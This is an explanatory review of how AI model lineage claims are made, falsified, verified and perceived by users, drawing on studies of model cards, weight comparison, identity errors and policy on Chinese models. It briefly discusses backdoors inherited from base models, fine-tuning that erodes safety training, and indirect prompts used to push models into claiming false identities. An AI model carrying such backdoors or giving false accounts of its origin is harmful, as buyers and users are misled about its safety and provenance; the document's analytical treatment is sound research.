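# False and Unverified Claims About an AI Model's Training Lineage: Effects on User Trust and Security

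## Model lineage and the claims made about it

An AI model's lineage is the chain of earlier models that its developers built on, together with the changes made at each step. According to *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), many developers modify a public model because training a large language model from scratch is expensive. A lineage claim is any statement, explicit or implied, about which earlier models a model came from and how. Such claims come from publishers, hosting sites, companies that sell access to models, and the models' own answers to users. People rely on these claims to decide which model to download, what they may legally do with it and how far to trust it.

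Suppose an insurance company wants a model to draft replies to customers. Its engineers find one on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, where the publisher wrongly describes it as a fine-tune of a well-known model with a good safety record. The publisher actually started from a model with no safety training and a licence that forbids commercial use. The engineers put it to work, and because the files load normally and the replies read well, they have no reason to check the description.

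### How developers make one model from another

The engineers' download consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns input into output. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The base model is the existing model whose weights a developer starts from; it may be raw or may already have had safety training. A derivative is a model made by changing or combining the weights of one or more earlier models.

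The most common way to derive one model from another is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new data or feedback. The developer copies the base model's weights and then trains them. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) notes that this training changes the weights only very slightly, so the child model's weights remain close to its parent's. A variant that needs less compute leaves the base weights frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the dominant method, LoRA, the adapter adds a matrix ΔW to each weight matrix W that it modifies. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) points out that the rank of ΔW (roughly, the number of independent directions in which it can alter the layer) cannot exceed a limit the developer sets beforehand. The paper's experiments used limits between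 8 and 64.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically and does not require new training. In the simplest case, each matrix in the merge is a weighted average of the parents' matrices, W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …, with shares α that add up to 1. Another popular method starts from a shared base B and adds a scaled portion of what each fine-tune changed, W = B + Σλᵢ(Wᵢ − B). This is also a weighted average, in which the base has the share 1 − Σλᵢ. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a self-published technical report by two independent developers, shows that the mainstream merging methods all take this form or come close to it. The merge therefore contains every parent's weights in diluted form.

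Quantization rounds a model's existing weights to a lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes as its developer releases it, while one four-bit version of Mistral-7B, a French open-weight model of that size, takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on behaviour without copying any weights. Comparing the two models' weights cannot reveal distillation, and a distilled model is not a derivative of its teacher in the sense used above. A developer can also combine the two methods by starting from the weights of one model and fine-tuning them on answers collected from a second. A full account of the resulting model's lineage has to include both source models.

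Horwitz, Kurer and their co-authors draw lineage as a graph, with an arrow from each parent to each child. The graph has no loops, since no model can be its own descendant, but it is not a simple tree, since a merged model has more than one parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 recorded descendants of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. Granite had eighteen direct children, thirteen of them quantized copies, and only two had children of their own. Elsewhere on the site, they found lines of descent nearly 40 generations long.

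### Where the claims come from

The insurer's engineers relied on a model card, the description that a publisher attaches to a released model. A card can cover the model's lineage, intended uses, training data and test results. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* recommends a full card but does not require one for publishing.

The card begins with a block of structured data that includes a base-model field. According to Hugging Face's guide, *Model Cards*, the publisher of a derivative can enter the identifier of the model it came from, or several identifiers for a merge. The site then displays the base model on the page and lets users search for models by ancestor. It also infers whether the relation is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, unless the publisher specifies it, but distillation is not on the list. Visitors can easily mistake the resulting link for the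 site's own finding. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the field as optional and unverified, and the entry need not come from the person who made the model. In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed the entry for one model page, and another user accepted it.

A model's name is often a claim about its lineage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and one of the top ten is named Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC. Anyone who knows the conventions can tell from this name what the ancestor is supposed to be (Meta's Llama 3.2, in its one-billion-weight size), as well as the further training (to follow instructions), the reduced precision and the software that runs it, but the name doesn't prove any of this.

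Claims about a model's lineage are harder to check when a company sells access to the model than when it publishes the weights, because customers do not normally receive weights to inspect. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A customer usually has only the seller's word about a fact like this. Cisco, the networking company, cites the case in its announcement of a tool for tracing where models come from.

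Finally, a user can ask the model what it is or who made it. The model generates this answer, called its self-identification, as it does any other text, without looking it up in a record of its training, so the answer can be wrong.

### False, unverified and missing claims

In the insurer's case, the publisher named one ancestor but used another. Other developers hide an ancestor they used. Wang and colleagues give the example of Llama3-V, whose makers claimed to have trained it from scratch. Bin Adil and Aamir describe it as substantially copied from a public model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers another deception, in which someone tries to take credit for another developer's model by obtaining a close relative of it and presenting that relative as its parent.

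An unverified claim is one that nobody independent has checked, though it may well be true. Accusations and denials can also be unverified. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and the analysis went offline. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the dispute continued in the international press while no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

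Some publishers make no claim about lineage at all. A blank base-model field is not a false claim, and Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool never to report a missing entry as an inconsistency. That seems right as a rule for making accusations, but a blank field can still mislead readers, who may naturally assume that the model had no parent. Omissions can also be partial, as when a card names a famous distant ancestor and skips the obscure model in between, where the important changes may have happened.

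A true and complete lineage claim can refer to a model that has since been removed. The atlas study identified 33,870 models at the root of some family and found that 1,612 of them no longer existed on the site. One of these was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, and 3,038 references to it were broken.

### What readers infer from a claim

The insurer's engineers read "fine-tune of a well-known model" and concluded several things that the publisher never stated. They expected the model to perform roughly as well as its supposed parent, which is reasonable when the stated lineage is true. In the atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues took about 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family, of which only 300 had a published score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. They predicted a model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest relatives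 in the graph. Their predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph. The method depends on the recorded links being accurate, so with the false label on the insurer's model, it would predict a score based on the wrong family.

The engineers also assumed they knew the licence. A reader can be wrong about the licence even when the publisher names the right parent. Laufer and his co-authors compared licences across 320,065 recorded parent-child pairs and found that 15% of the children listed a different licence from their parent. Most of the changes were from restrictive terms to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, restricts some uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. When children of Gemma models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no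 such terms. Not every change is a breach, but a company that reads only the child's page may be bound by conditions it has never seen, and if the stated lineage is also false, it has no way to find them.

A model's company and country of origin matter to buyers for legal and policy reasons; Cisco mentions export controls and licences that restrict use by company size. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and found that 34% went to models from unaffiliated users, 24% to models from international or online groups, 17% to models from China and 16% to models from the United States. More than half of downloads therefore went to models whose publisher has no clear home country. If such a model is a derivative, its base model is the best clue to its origin. The same study found that firms and hobbyists who quantize, fine-tune and repackage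 other people's models now form a separate layer between the original developers and the users.

The last inference, about safety, harms the insurer most. Its engineers assumed that the well-known model's safety training and testing covered the version they had downloaded. Even when the label is accurate, it is an open question whether safety training survives fine-tuning. Cisco stresses the opposite danger, that models can inherit flaws from their ancestors, and warns that a company that does not know a model's ancestry cannot tell, after an incident, which of its other systems share the fault.

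### How much lineage is on record

Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. They also cite the atlas study's finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parentage.

In 2024, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen analysed an earlier, smaller collection of about 800,000 models, of which about 290,000 had no model card. They used Meta's language model Llama 3 to read the other 510,000 cards, and it classified about 35% of them as containing no useful information about the model's pre-trained ancestor. These two groups total about 470,000 models, or 59% of the collection, although the figure given in the paper's main text is "over 60%".

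The 60% is a share of all models on the site, including those trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. These models count toward the 60% if their cards are missing or have no lineage information, and the survey does not separate them out. The share of derivatives whose makers failed to name a parent could therefore be a good deal lower. The figure also does not measure concealment.

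The "60% missing" figure also understates the gap, because many of the 330,000 cards counted as informative named only the root of the model family. After reading 500 cards by hand, Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the direct parent. That would be at most 165,000 models, about a fifth of the total.

Later counts only partly match these findings. The atlas study covered 1.5 million models and found about 400,000 recorded parent-child links, so at most slightly more than a quarter of the models had a recorded parent. It also found that over 50% of models had no card. Laufer and his co-authors counted 1.86 million models a few months later and found cards for 67%, which is closer to the 2024 survey. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each team accepted as a card, since the shortest card in the Laufer data has only 11 characters.

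Even when a model has a card, the card may contain little information. The median card is 238 words long. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase that marks them as automatically generated. Even for popular models, the site's own metadata often lacked derivations and other details, so Longpre's team paid trained annotators to record them for the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week since June 2020.

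Horwitz and colleagues think compulsory documentation is "doomed to fail" because programmers have long praised documentation but seldom written it, and because a new rule would not help with the millions of models already online. Their objection concerns fields left blank, but a compulsory field would not have helped the insurer either, because the publisher of its model had already filled it in.

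## Four views on how much a lineage claim should count

The insurer's engineers had no reason to doubt the model's false label, and experts disagree about what they should have done. Security researchers at Cisco would have them compare the model's weights with those of its supposed parent. Research on fine-tuning supports setting the ancestry aside and testing the model itself. Some developers of open models seem content to rely on other developers to notice a false label. Some American legislators would first ask which country the model came from.

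### Verifying the ancestry

When Cisco announced its tool for tracing where models come from, it argued that companies without technical checks are "trusting claims that no one has validated". Its reason is that renaming a model doesn't remove the flaws, licence terms or legal obligations that come with its weights. For the legal obligations, it cites laws such as the EU's AI Act, which require documentation of how developers built high-risk systems.

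Suppose that six months after installing its model, the insurer learns that researchers have found a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, in a base model. The insurer's staff see a different base listed on their model's card and conclude that the warning does not apply to them. If the card is false, careful record-keeping has only made them more confident in the wrong answer. The configuration file that comes with the weights would not help either. Cisco points out that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use the same standard building blocks, so a description of the architecture cannot show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones.

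Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution* defines two models as related only if a causal chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Each link can be further training, distillation (even though it copies no weights), a mechanical change such as quantization or merging, or an exact copy. A shared architecture, shared training data or a shared family name does not count, so Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated under this definition. Cisco kept the definition narrow because a looser one would extend licence claims to every model with a common design and give auditors too many false alarms.

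Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link: documentation from the releasing organisation that names the parent and the method, a direct comparison of the model files, or a peer-reviewed or widely cited analysis by a third party. In doubtful cases it presumes that the models are independent, reasoning that a wrong accusation does immediate damage, whereas a later review may still catch a missed link. The weak point is the documentation criterion, which, read literally, would accept the insurer's false model card as proof because the organisation that released the model wrote it.

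Shang and colleagues see lineage verification as a foundation for legal accountability. In their scheme, an owner who suspects copying first compares the two models' behaviour without access to the suspect model's weights. If the comparison supports the suspicion, the owner obtains those weights through legal channels, and a trusted authority decides whether one model descends from the other. The claimant has to supply supporting evidence, under the principle "he who asserts must prove". This gives the accused developer some protection, but the scheme requires an authority that both sides accept and that can obtain the weights. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, no neutral party could even repeat the accusers' analysis.

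### Testing the model itself

A true label could also have misled the insurer. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that two open-weight models became more likely to fulfil harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. The team, at the National Research Council Canada, thinks most well-meaning developers are "likely unaware that they are deploying an LLM with reduced safety". Their paper is about how to measure safety and takes no position on lineage claims. But it supports the argument that if ordinary fine-tuning can undo the property the insurer cares about, the insurer should measure that property in the model it plans to use.

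Companies that train heavily on top of an open model make a related argument about performance. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. He also said that Composer 2's benchmark results differ considerably from Kimi's, according to ZDNet Korea's *美 커서, 中 모델로 코딩 AI 개발 인정…여파는?*. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) put Cursor's share at 85% for the next version, Composer 2.5. Florian Brand, a doctoral researcher at Trier University, also thinks that the base model's origin is not the most critical issue. He told Maruccia that the extra fine-tuning is the real reason for these companies' success (*US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*).

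Shares of computing measure how much work a company did, but not how far the model moved from its ancestor. Tenet, a legal model that the American company Harvey built on Kimi K3, is a better example. According to Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Harvey trained it for about two months in roughly 1,750 simulated legal work settings. By Harvey's account, Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as Kimi K3 and largely kept Kimi K3's general legal knowledge. A buyer would need to know Tenet's ancestry to see where that knowledge came from, but would badly underestimate what Tenet can do by looking only at Kimi K3.

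A single round of direct testing may mislead. Fraser and colleagues gave one fine-tuned model the same racist request twice, and it rebuked the user once and complied the other time. The team recommends repeated runs, but these cover only the situations that testers think of. The insurer could ask its model thousands of questions about claims and premiums without ever typing the trigger for a backdoor.

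### Relying on public weights and attribution

Developers of open models expect other people to build on their work, and some are relaxed about how prominently they are credited. When it emerged that Composer 2 derived from Kimi, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, replied, "This is the open model ecosystem we love to support", as quoted by the investor Tunguz. Maruccia reports that when there were signs that the American company Cognition had built a coding model on the GLM series, GLM's Chinese developer, Zhipu, took the view that such reuse is not necessarily negative and could benefit open-source work.

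It is easy to argue that public weights make formal verification unnecessary, though neither company went that far. Anyone can download an open-weight model, compare it with its supposed parent and publish the result. A company that hides its base model risks embarrassment when somebody finds out. In Cursor's case that took a few hours, and a co-founder then conceded that the company should have named Kimi at the start. Some licences also make attribution a legal requirement. This arrangement places almost no burden on small developers, whereas a compulsory check on every upload would burden hobbyists most.

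The recent exposures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because both depended on slips by the seller. The developer who identified Composer 2's base intercepted the product's network traffic and found an identifier containing Kimi's name. He did not inspect any weights, since he was using a paid service. He also said that the previous version had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon closed the gap. Cognition had said only that it used "a leading base model", and people suspected GLM when users asked the product about its foundation and it appeared to mention that series.

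Even when a model's weights are public, someone still has to examine them. Famous products attract curious developers, but the insurer's model was an obscure upload among millions. Attribution also benefits the original developer more directly than the customer. Moonshot had reason to be satisfied because Cursor was using Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company, but Cursor's customers did not learn from that arrangement what they were buying.

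### Accepting or refusing a model by its origin

In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than hardware, since a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

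The committees found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, testing the model is not enough, because a clean result leaves some risk that the buyer cannot measure. The buyer may then reasonably decide based on how much it trusts the people who trained the model.

The chairmen also worry about dependence, which no one could detect by testing the model. They note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company keeps the weights it has already downloaded, so the main danger is losing access to later versions or having to accept worse terms for them.

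According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The particular company a model comes from can also matter. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies, and Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

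Other proposals leave the decision to buyers. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

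The main objection is that origin is a poor proxy for risk. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) write that a rule based on the publisher's country can miss foreign ancestry in a model released by a domestic company. It can also catch a foreign model that a company runs on its own machines, where the publisher receives no data and cannot change anything. Unnamed industry sources similarly told ZDNet Korea that security depended more on how a company handles its data, including whether it runs the model in-house, than on where the model came from.

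Nvidia's Nemotron family illustrates the first error. Nvidia is American, but its documentation states that it built some Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and a company called VAIL, tested whether this ancestry was still detectable. They took each Nemotron model with a documented Qwen base, listed the models most similar to it and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's method, which compares weights, gave an average of 20.9%, compared with Qwen's 12.0% share of the catalogue. VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, gave 28.1%, compared with 14.9%. For Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama, the two methods gave zero and 3.9%. Qwen ancestry was therefore still detectable on average in models released by an American company, but these averages come from two hand-picked catalogues and cannot prove the parentage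 of any single model.

This objection works against a rule based only on who published the model. The House committees also worry about renamed derivatives, so they could reply that the rule should depend on where the weights came from. They would then have to decide how much foreign influence makes a model foreign. Wu reports that the American company Thinking Machines largely followed DeepSeek's architecture for its Inkling model and used Kimi, among other models, to generate data for an early stage of training, though it did not start from Chinese weights. The House committees accuse Chinese developers of harvesting the outputs of American models to copy their abilities, which would be influence in the other direction. Under Cisco's definition, formal distillation creates a lineage link, while training on synthetic data alone currently does not, so a model's nationality could depend on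 a fairly fine technical distinction.

### Where the views are compatible

Chang and colleagues accept that lineage shows only how a flaw could have reached a model, and that finding out whether it did requires a separate evaluation. The insurer could use its model's verified ancestry to decide which known flaws to test for. Public weights help with both verification and testing, because Cisco's tool works only on models whose weights it can download.

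Some disagreements about origin also disappear once the buyer says what it is worried about. If the insurer fears that customer data will leak abroad, it needs to know who hosts the model and who can update it. If it fears an inherited flaw, it needs to know the model's lineage and test for the flaw. A government applying sanctions may care about the publisher's nationality for its own sake. Chang and colleagues accept nationality as a legitimate criterion as long as nobody treats it as evidence about the model's technical independence.

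A ban on models of a certain origin depends on technical verification more than its supporters tend to stress. VentureBeat observed that companies already have an incentive to obscure their use of a Chinese base model. A ban or a public disclosure rule would strengthen that incentive, because an honest answer would hurt the company more. Unverified statements about origin therefore become less reliable as buyers and governments give origin more weight.

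### Five questions that divide the views

Most of what remains in dispute is factual.

1. Do people act on lineage claims? If users and buyers pay no attention to them, a false claim does little harm and checking it is wasted effort. Supporters of disclosure rules assume that buyers will respond to what they read.

2. Does safety training survive in derivatives? If it mostly does, an accurate label naming a well-tested base gives the insurer some real reassurance. If it does not, the insurer has to test for safety whatever the label says.

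3. Do flaws survive? A derivative might lose its parent's refusals and keep its parent's backdoor, so this needs a separate answer. Cisco's argument about tracing incidents depends on it, as does part of the House committees' case against Chinese base models.

4. Can anyone detect a false claim without accusing the innocent? Even a low error rate adds up when a tool makes many comparisons. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a hundred, checking an original model against the 184 in Cisco's catalogue would produce almost two false matches on average. People who trust the community to expose false claims face the same problem, since volunteers can also make wrong accusations.

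5. Can signatures replace detection? A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. Developers could sign a statement of which base model and data they used, known as an attestation, and buyers would then have no need to infer ancestry from the weights. The difficulty is whether a valid signature gives buyers enough reason to believe what the signer wrote.

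## How statements about origin change what users believe

A user may notice that a model has named the wrong maker, or may believe a false label about the model's origin and never learn that it was false. Researchers have studied both situations and recorded very different reactions.

### When users notice a wrong name

Spark is a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. In one exchange it appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and when the user asked for technical details, it linked to OpenAI's site for programmers. People began to suspect that iFlytek had repackaged ChatGPT. The company denied it and said models trained on similar public data give similar answers.

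*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such errors were by asking 27 models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Kimi, up to 77 questions about their identity. Some developers had trained their models to handle the obvious wording, so the team rephrased the questions and asked American models in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Seven of the 27 models (25.9%) misstated something about themselves, most often who had created them. Spark was no longer among them, and answered every identity question with the same few lines about iFlytek. Developers have since replaced most of the 27 models, so the 25.9% is now mainly of historical interest.

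The team also ran a survey through the online platform Credamo and kept 208 of 244 responses. About half the respondents lived in Asia, and almost two thirds were 30 or younger. Respondents first listed the tasks they used language models for. The questionnaire then described a series of faults and asked, after each one, which tasks they would still give the model.

Six of the eight faults were errors about identity: the model calls itself by another model's name, gives out another model's link, claims another model's abilities, describes itself wrongly, claims a close tie to another company, or names another company as its creator. In the other two, which were unrelated to identity, the model claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 or answers the same question differently the second time.

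The respondents initially chose a total of 591 tasks. That total fell by 13.7% after the numerical error, by 28.3% after the inconsistent answers, and by 34.5% to 40.6% after the identity errors. The wrong link caused the largest drop. The table shows the change in the number of people willing to use the model for each task.

| Task | People at the start | Numerical error | Inconsistent answers | Identity errors (lowest to highest of six) |
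|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 113 | −39.8% | −50.4% | −61.9% to −67.3% |
| Professional questions | 38 | −34.2% | −44.7% | −39.5% to −60.5% |
| Professional tasks | 61 | −11.5% | −39.3% | −34.4% to −50.8% |
| Help with writing | 120 | −15.0% | −33.3% | −38.3% to −46.7% |
| General questions | 92 | −1.1% | −26.1% | −25.0% to −40.2% |
| Creative writing | 102 | −1.0% | 0.0% | −28.4% to −33.3% |
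| Entertainment | 65 | +6.2% | −7.7% | +7.7% to +30.8% |

Education was affected most, as one might expect, since wrong answers there do harm. More surprisingly, around 30% withdrew when a model used for creative writing got its identity wrong, though hardly anyone minded when it was bad at arithmetic or changed its answers. Doubts about accuracy can't easily explain that, so some respondents may have been worried about honesty or originality.

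When asked what causes such errors, 35.6% of respondents chose wrong information in the training data, 34.1% chose faults in the model's design or operation, and 29.8% thought, like Spark's critics, that the model might have plagiarised another. Nearly half (49.0%) said identity errors made them disappointed in the company behind the model, while 29.3% said their attitude would not change.

### How far to trust the survey

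Respondents in this survey read about a "model A" that claimed to be "model B"; they did not interact with a model that misidentified itself. The two names had no reputation attached, and respondents knew from the question that the claim was false. A user who asks a real product who made it usually isn't told when the answer is false. The survey therefore measures how people think they would react to an error they had discovered, but not how a false claim affects people who believe it.

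The percentages also compare answers to two different questions. Respondents first reported what they used language models for, and later which tasks they would still give to a faulty one. Someone who had never used a model for entertainment could still select it in the second question, which may account for much of the rise. Li and colleagues suggest that users might find a model's mistake about its name amusing, which may also be true, but an increase from 65 people to 85 is hardly evidence that the error made respondents trust the model more.

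A more serious problem is that the starting numbers in the text and the table disagree. In the text, the team reports that 86 people, or 72.3%, used models for help with writing, which implies 119 respondents rather than 208. The table starts from 120 people for writing. For entertainment, the text has 39 people and the table has 65. The team does not explain these differences, and every percentage change depends on the starting figure.

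The rest of the paper has smaller discrepancies. Two of the twelve proprietary models are described as confused in the text, but three are in a table. The team also writes that every identity error reduced willingness by more than 35%, but one of the reported reductions is 34.5%.

The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. The printed questionnaire puts the ordinary faults before the identity errors, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling them, so respondents may have ticked fewer boxes as they grew tired. However, the totals do not keep falling from one identity error to the next, which is some evidence against this explanation. Two of the identity questions also use almost the same example, a model that claims "company B" created it, and they produced similar drops of 37.4% and 35.5%.

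The survey is reasonable evidence that many people dislike identity errors and say they would use a model less because of them, but weaker evidence that they mind these errors more than any other fault. For general questions, a model that called itself by the wrong name lost 25.0% of its users, slightly fewer than a model that gave inconsistent answers.

### Why a model may name the wrong maker

A model generates its self-identification the same way it generates other text, so the answer depends on its training data. Li and colleagues point out that general training data contain many references to other models, and that a model may reproduce these when identifying itself unless its developer has trained it to answer correctly. A model can therefore name OpenAI as its developer even if its actual developer never used OpenAI's weights.

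A model's answer about its origin can also depend on the language of the question. Li and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Chinese training text that mentions Wenxin is a much simpler explanation than Google secretly building on Baidu's model.

Distillation is another possible cause. When a developer trains a model on answers from a rival's model, some of those answers may be ones in which the rival's model identifies itself by name, and the new model can learn to use that name. In that case the wrong name is a clue to how the developer built the model, but not evidence of copied weights.

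Li and colleagues tried to rule out reuse by comparing how often different parts of speech appeared in the models' answers. Two versions of GPT-2 had very similar patterns, but the models that misidentified themselves differed markedly from the models they had named. The team concluded that these were separate models and that the misidentifications were hallucinations.

This is a weak argument. Fine-tuning can change a model's style a good deal, so a derivative might well fail the test. A model distilled on a small set of answers could pick up a name without the style. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek and Yi, which come from different companies, looked alike on one set of questions and quite different on another. And calling the mistake a "hallucination" doesn't explain why the model produced that name rather than another.

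### What newer models say about themselves

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of how well models identify themselves seem to contradict each other because they counted different answers as correct. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 recent models ten times each what they were, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8.0%) gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right family in 314 of 320 trials.

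None of those four models gave its exact name either. A model that answers only "Claude" gets its family right but would fail a test that requires the version, so the 8.0% does not mean that the other 92% of answers named a rival. Models without a reasoning step did worse in the 2025 experiments, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no clear ability to identify themselves.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used twelve indirect prompts to try to make models misidentify themselves. One prompt was about a detective who must name the organisation behind the model, and another was about a museum label fifty years from now. A second model put these prompts to each of 16 target models and could follow up as many as three times, with increasingly direct questions. The share of conversations in which the target flatly claimed a wrong identity ranged from zero to 82%, and most of the wrong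 answers named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These rates were measured under pressure, and some of the prompts practically invite fiction. A language model did all the final scoring, and when the researchers checked some of its verdicts, they found that it had not consistently separated direct claims from hedged ones.

Krishna and Jain's comparison of successive versions is more informative. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. They suspect that distillation puts the wrong names into models, but they call their results correlational. They think the developers may have strengthened identity training between versions. If so, a developer can remove most of these errors without changing the model's lineage.

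A model also cannot work out its identity by inspecting its own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell which of the ten had produced a given passage, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Only four or five of them ever named themselves as the author.

### What a self-identification proves

When a model names another developer, as one called Rio 3.5 did, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often models descended from that developer's give the name than unrelated models do. As a hypothetical example, suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model descends from a famous one. If 90% of true descendants would give the famous name, but so would 30% of unrelated models because it appears so often on the web, hearing the name raises the probability only to about 14%. If the developer were obscure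 and just 1% of unrelated models would name it, the same answer would raise the probability to about 83%. A model's claim to be ChatGPT is therefore much weaker evidence than a claim that names a company few people have heard of.

Asking a model the same question again adds little evidence, because every answer comes from the same training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ten identical answers therefore count for scarcely more than one. Copied weights are an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI has never published GPT-4o-mini's weights, but distillation and ordinary web text are both possible.

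A correct-sounding name is no more reliable, because developers can train a model to give any name. The publisher who listed a false base model on the insurer's model card could also have trained the model to repeat the falsehood. The engineers would then have seen the card and the model agree, although both statements came from the publisher. Developers are less likely to disguise a model's habits on unrelated questions by accident. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers identified the correct model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time.

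### When users believe a false label

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) describes an experiment in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot whose stated origin was false or at least fictional. Half of the descriptions introduced it as DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and the other half as ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Every participant was talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

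Participants first stated their view on one of two claims: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. They then read a description of the chatbot and rated their trust in it. The chatbot argued against their position for three rounds, after which they gave a final rating of the claim. The researchers excluded 40 people who later failed to recall the chatbot's description, so inattention to the description cannot explain the results.

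The Chinese label slightly lowered what the researchers call human-like trust, which is trust in the model's benevolence and integrity (d = 0.26). Trust in the model's competence was the same under both labels. After the debate, participants also rated the two chatbots similarly for objectivity.

The debates moved participants' average rating towards the chatbot's position, from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. Some of this shift may be ordinary drift towards the middle, because the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. Such drift would not affect the comparison between the labels, where the researchers found no significant difference. They estimated that the data were about twelve times more likely if the label had no effect on persuasion than if it had one. They could rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more, but a small effect is still possible.

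The researchers found no sign of hidden resistance in the transcripts. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and the proportion was roughly equal under the two labels. Participants also conceded points equally often under both labels, but the researchers could not establish whether they argued back more often under one label than the other.

A national label might matter more in other circumstances, because neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, as a debate about Taiwan would, and the chatbot was polite throughout. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which people who perceived a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. They suggest that Americans may react more strongly to a domestic political opponent than to a distant foreign rival.

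### Stated trust and actual reliance

Stated trust is what people report about a system, while reliance is what they do with its output. Li and colleagues measured only what people said, including what they said they would do. Liu and colleagues measured trust ratings and one form of reliance, how much participants changed their opinions. In three of the four combinations of label and topic, the ratings did not predict the amount of change. In the fourth, where a supposedly Chinese model discussed surveillance, participants who rated its benevolence and integrity more highly changed their opinions less. Liu and colleagues treat this last pattern as an idea for future work.

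The two studies are compatible. A model that gets its own name wrong has made a visible mistake, which gives users a reason to doubt its other answers. Users may infer something about the developer's motives from a national label, but they learn nothing from it about whether the model works. Liu and colleagues think their participants judged the chatbot's arguments as the output of a tool, so doubts about its character had little influence.

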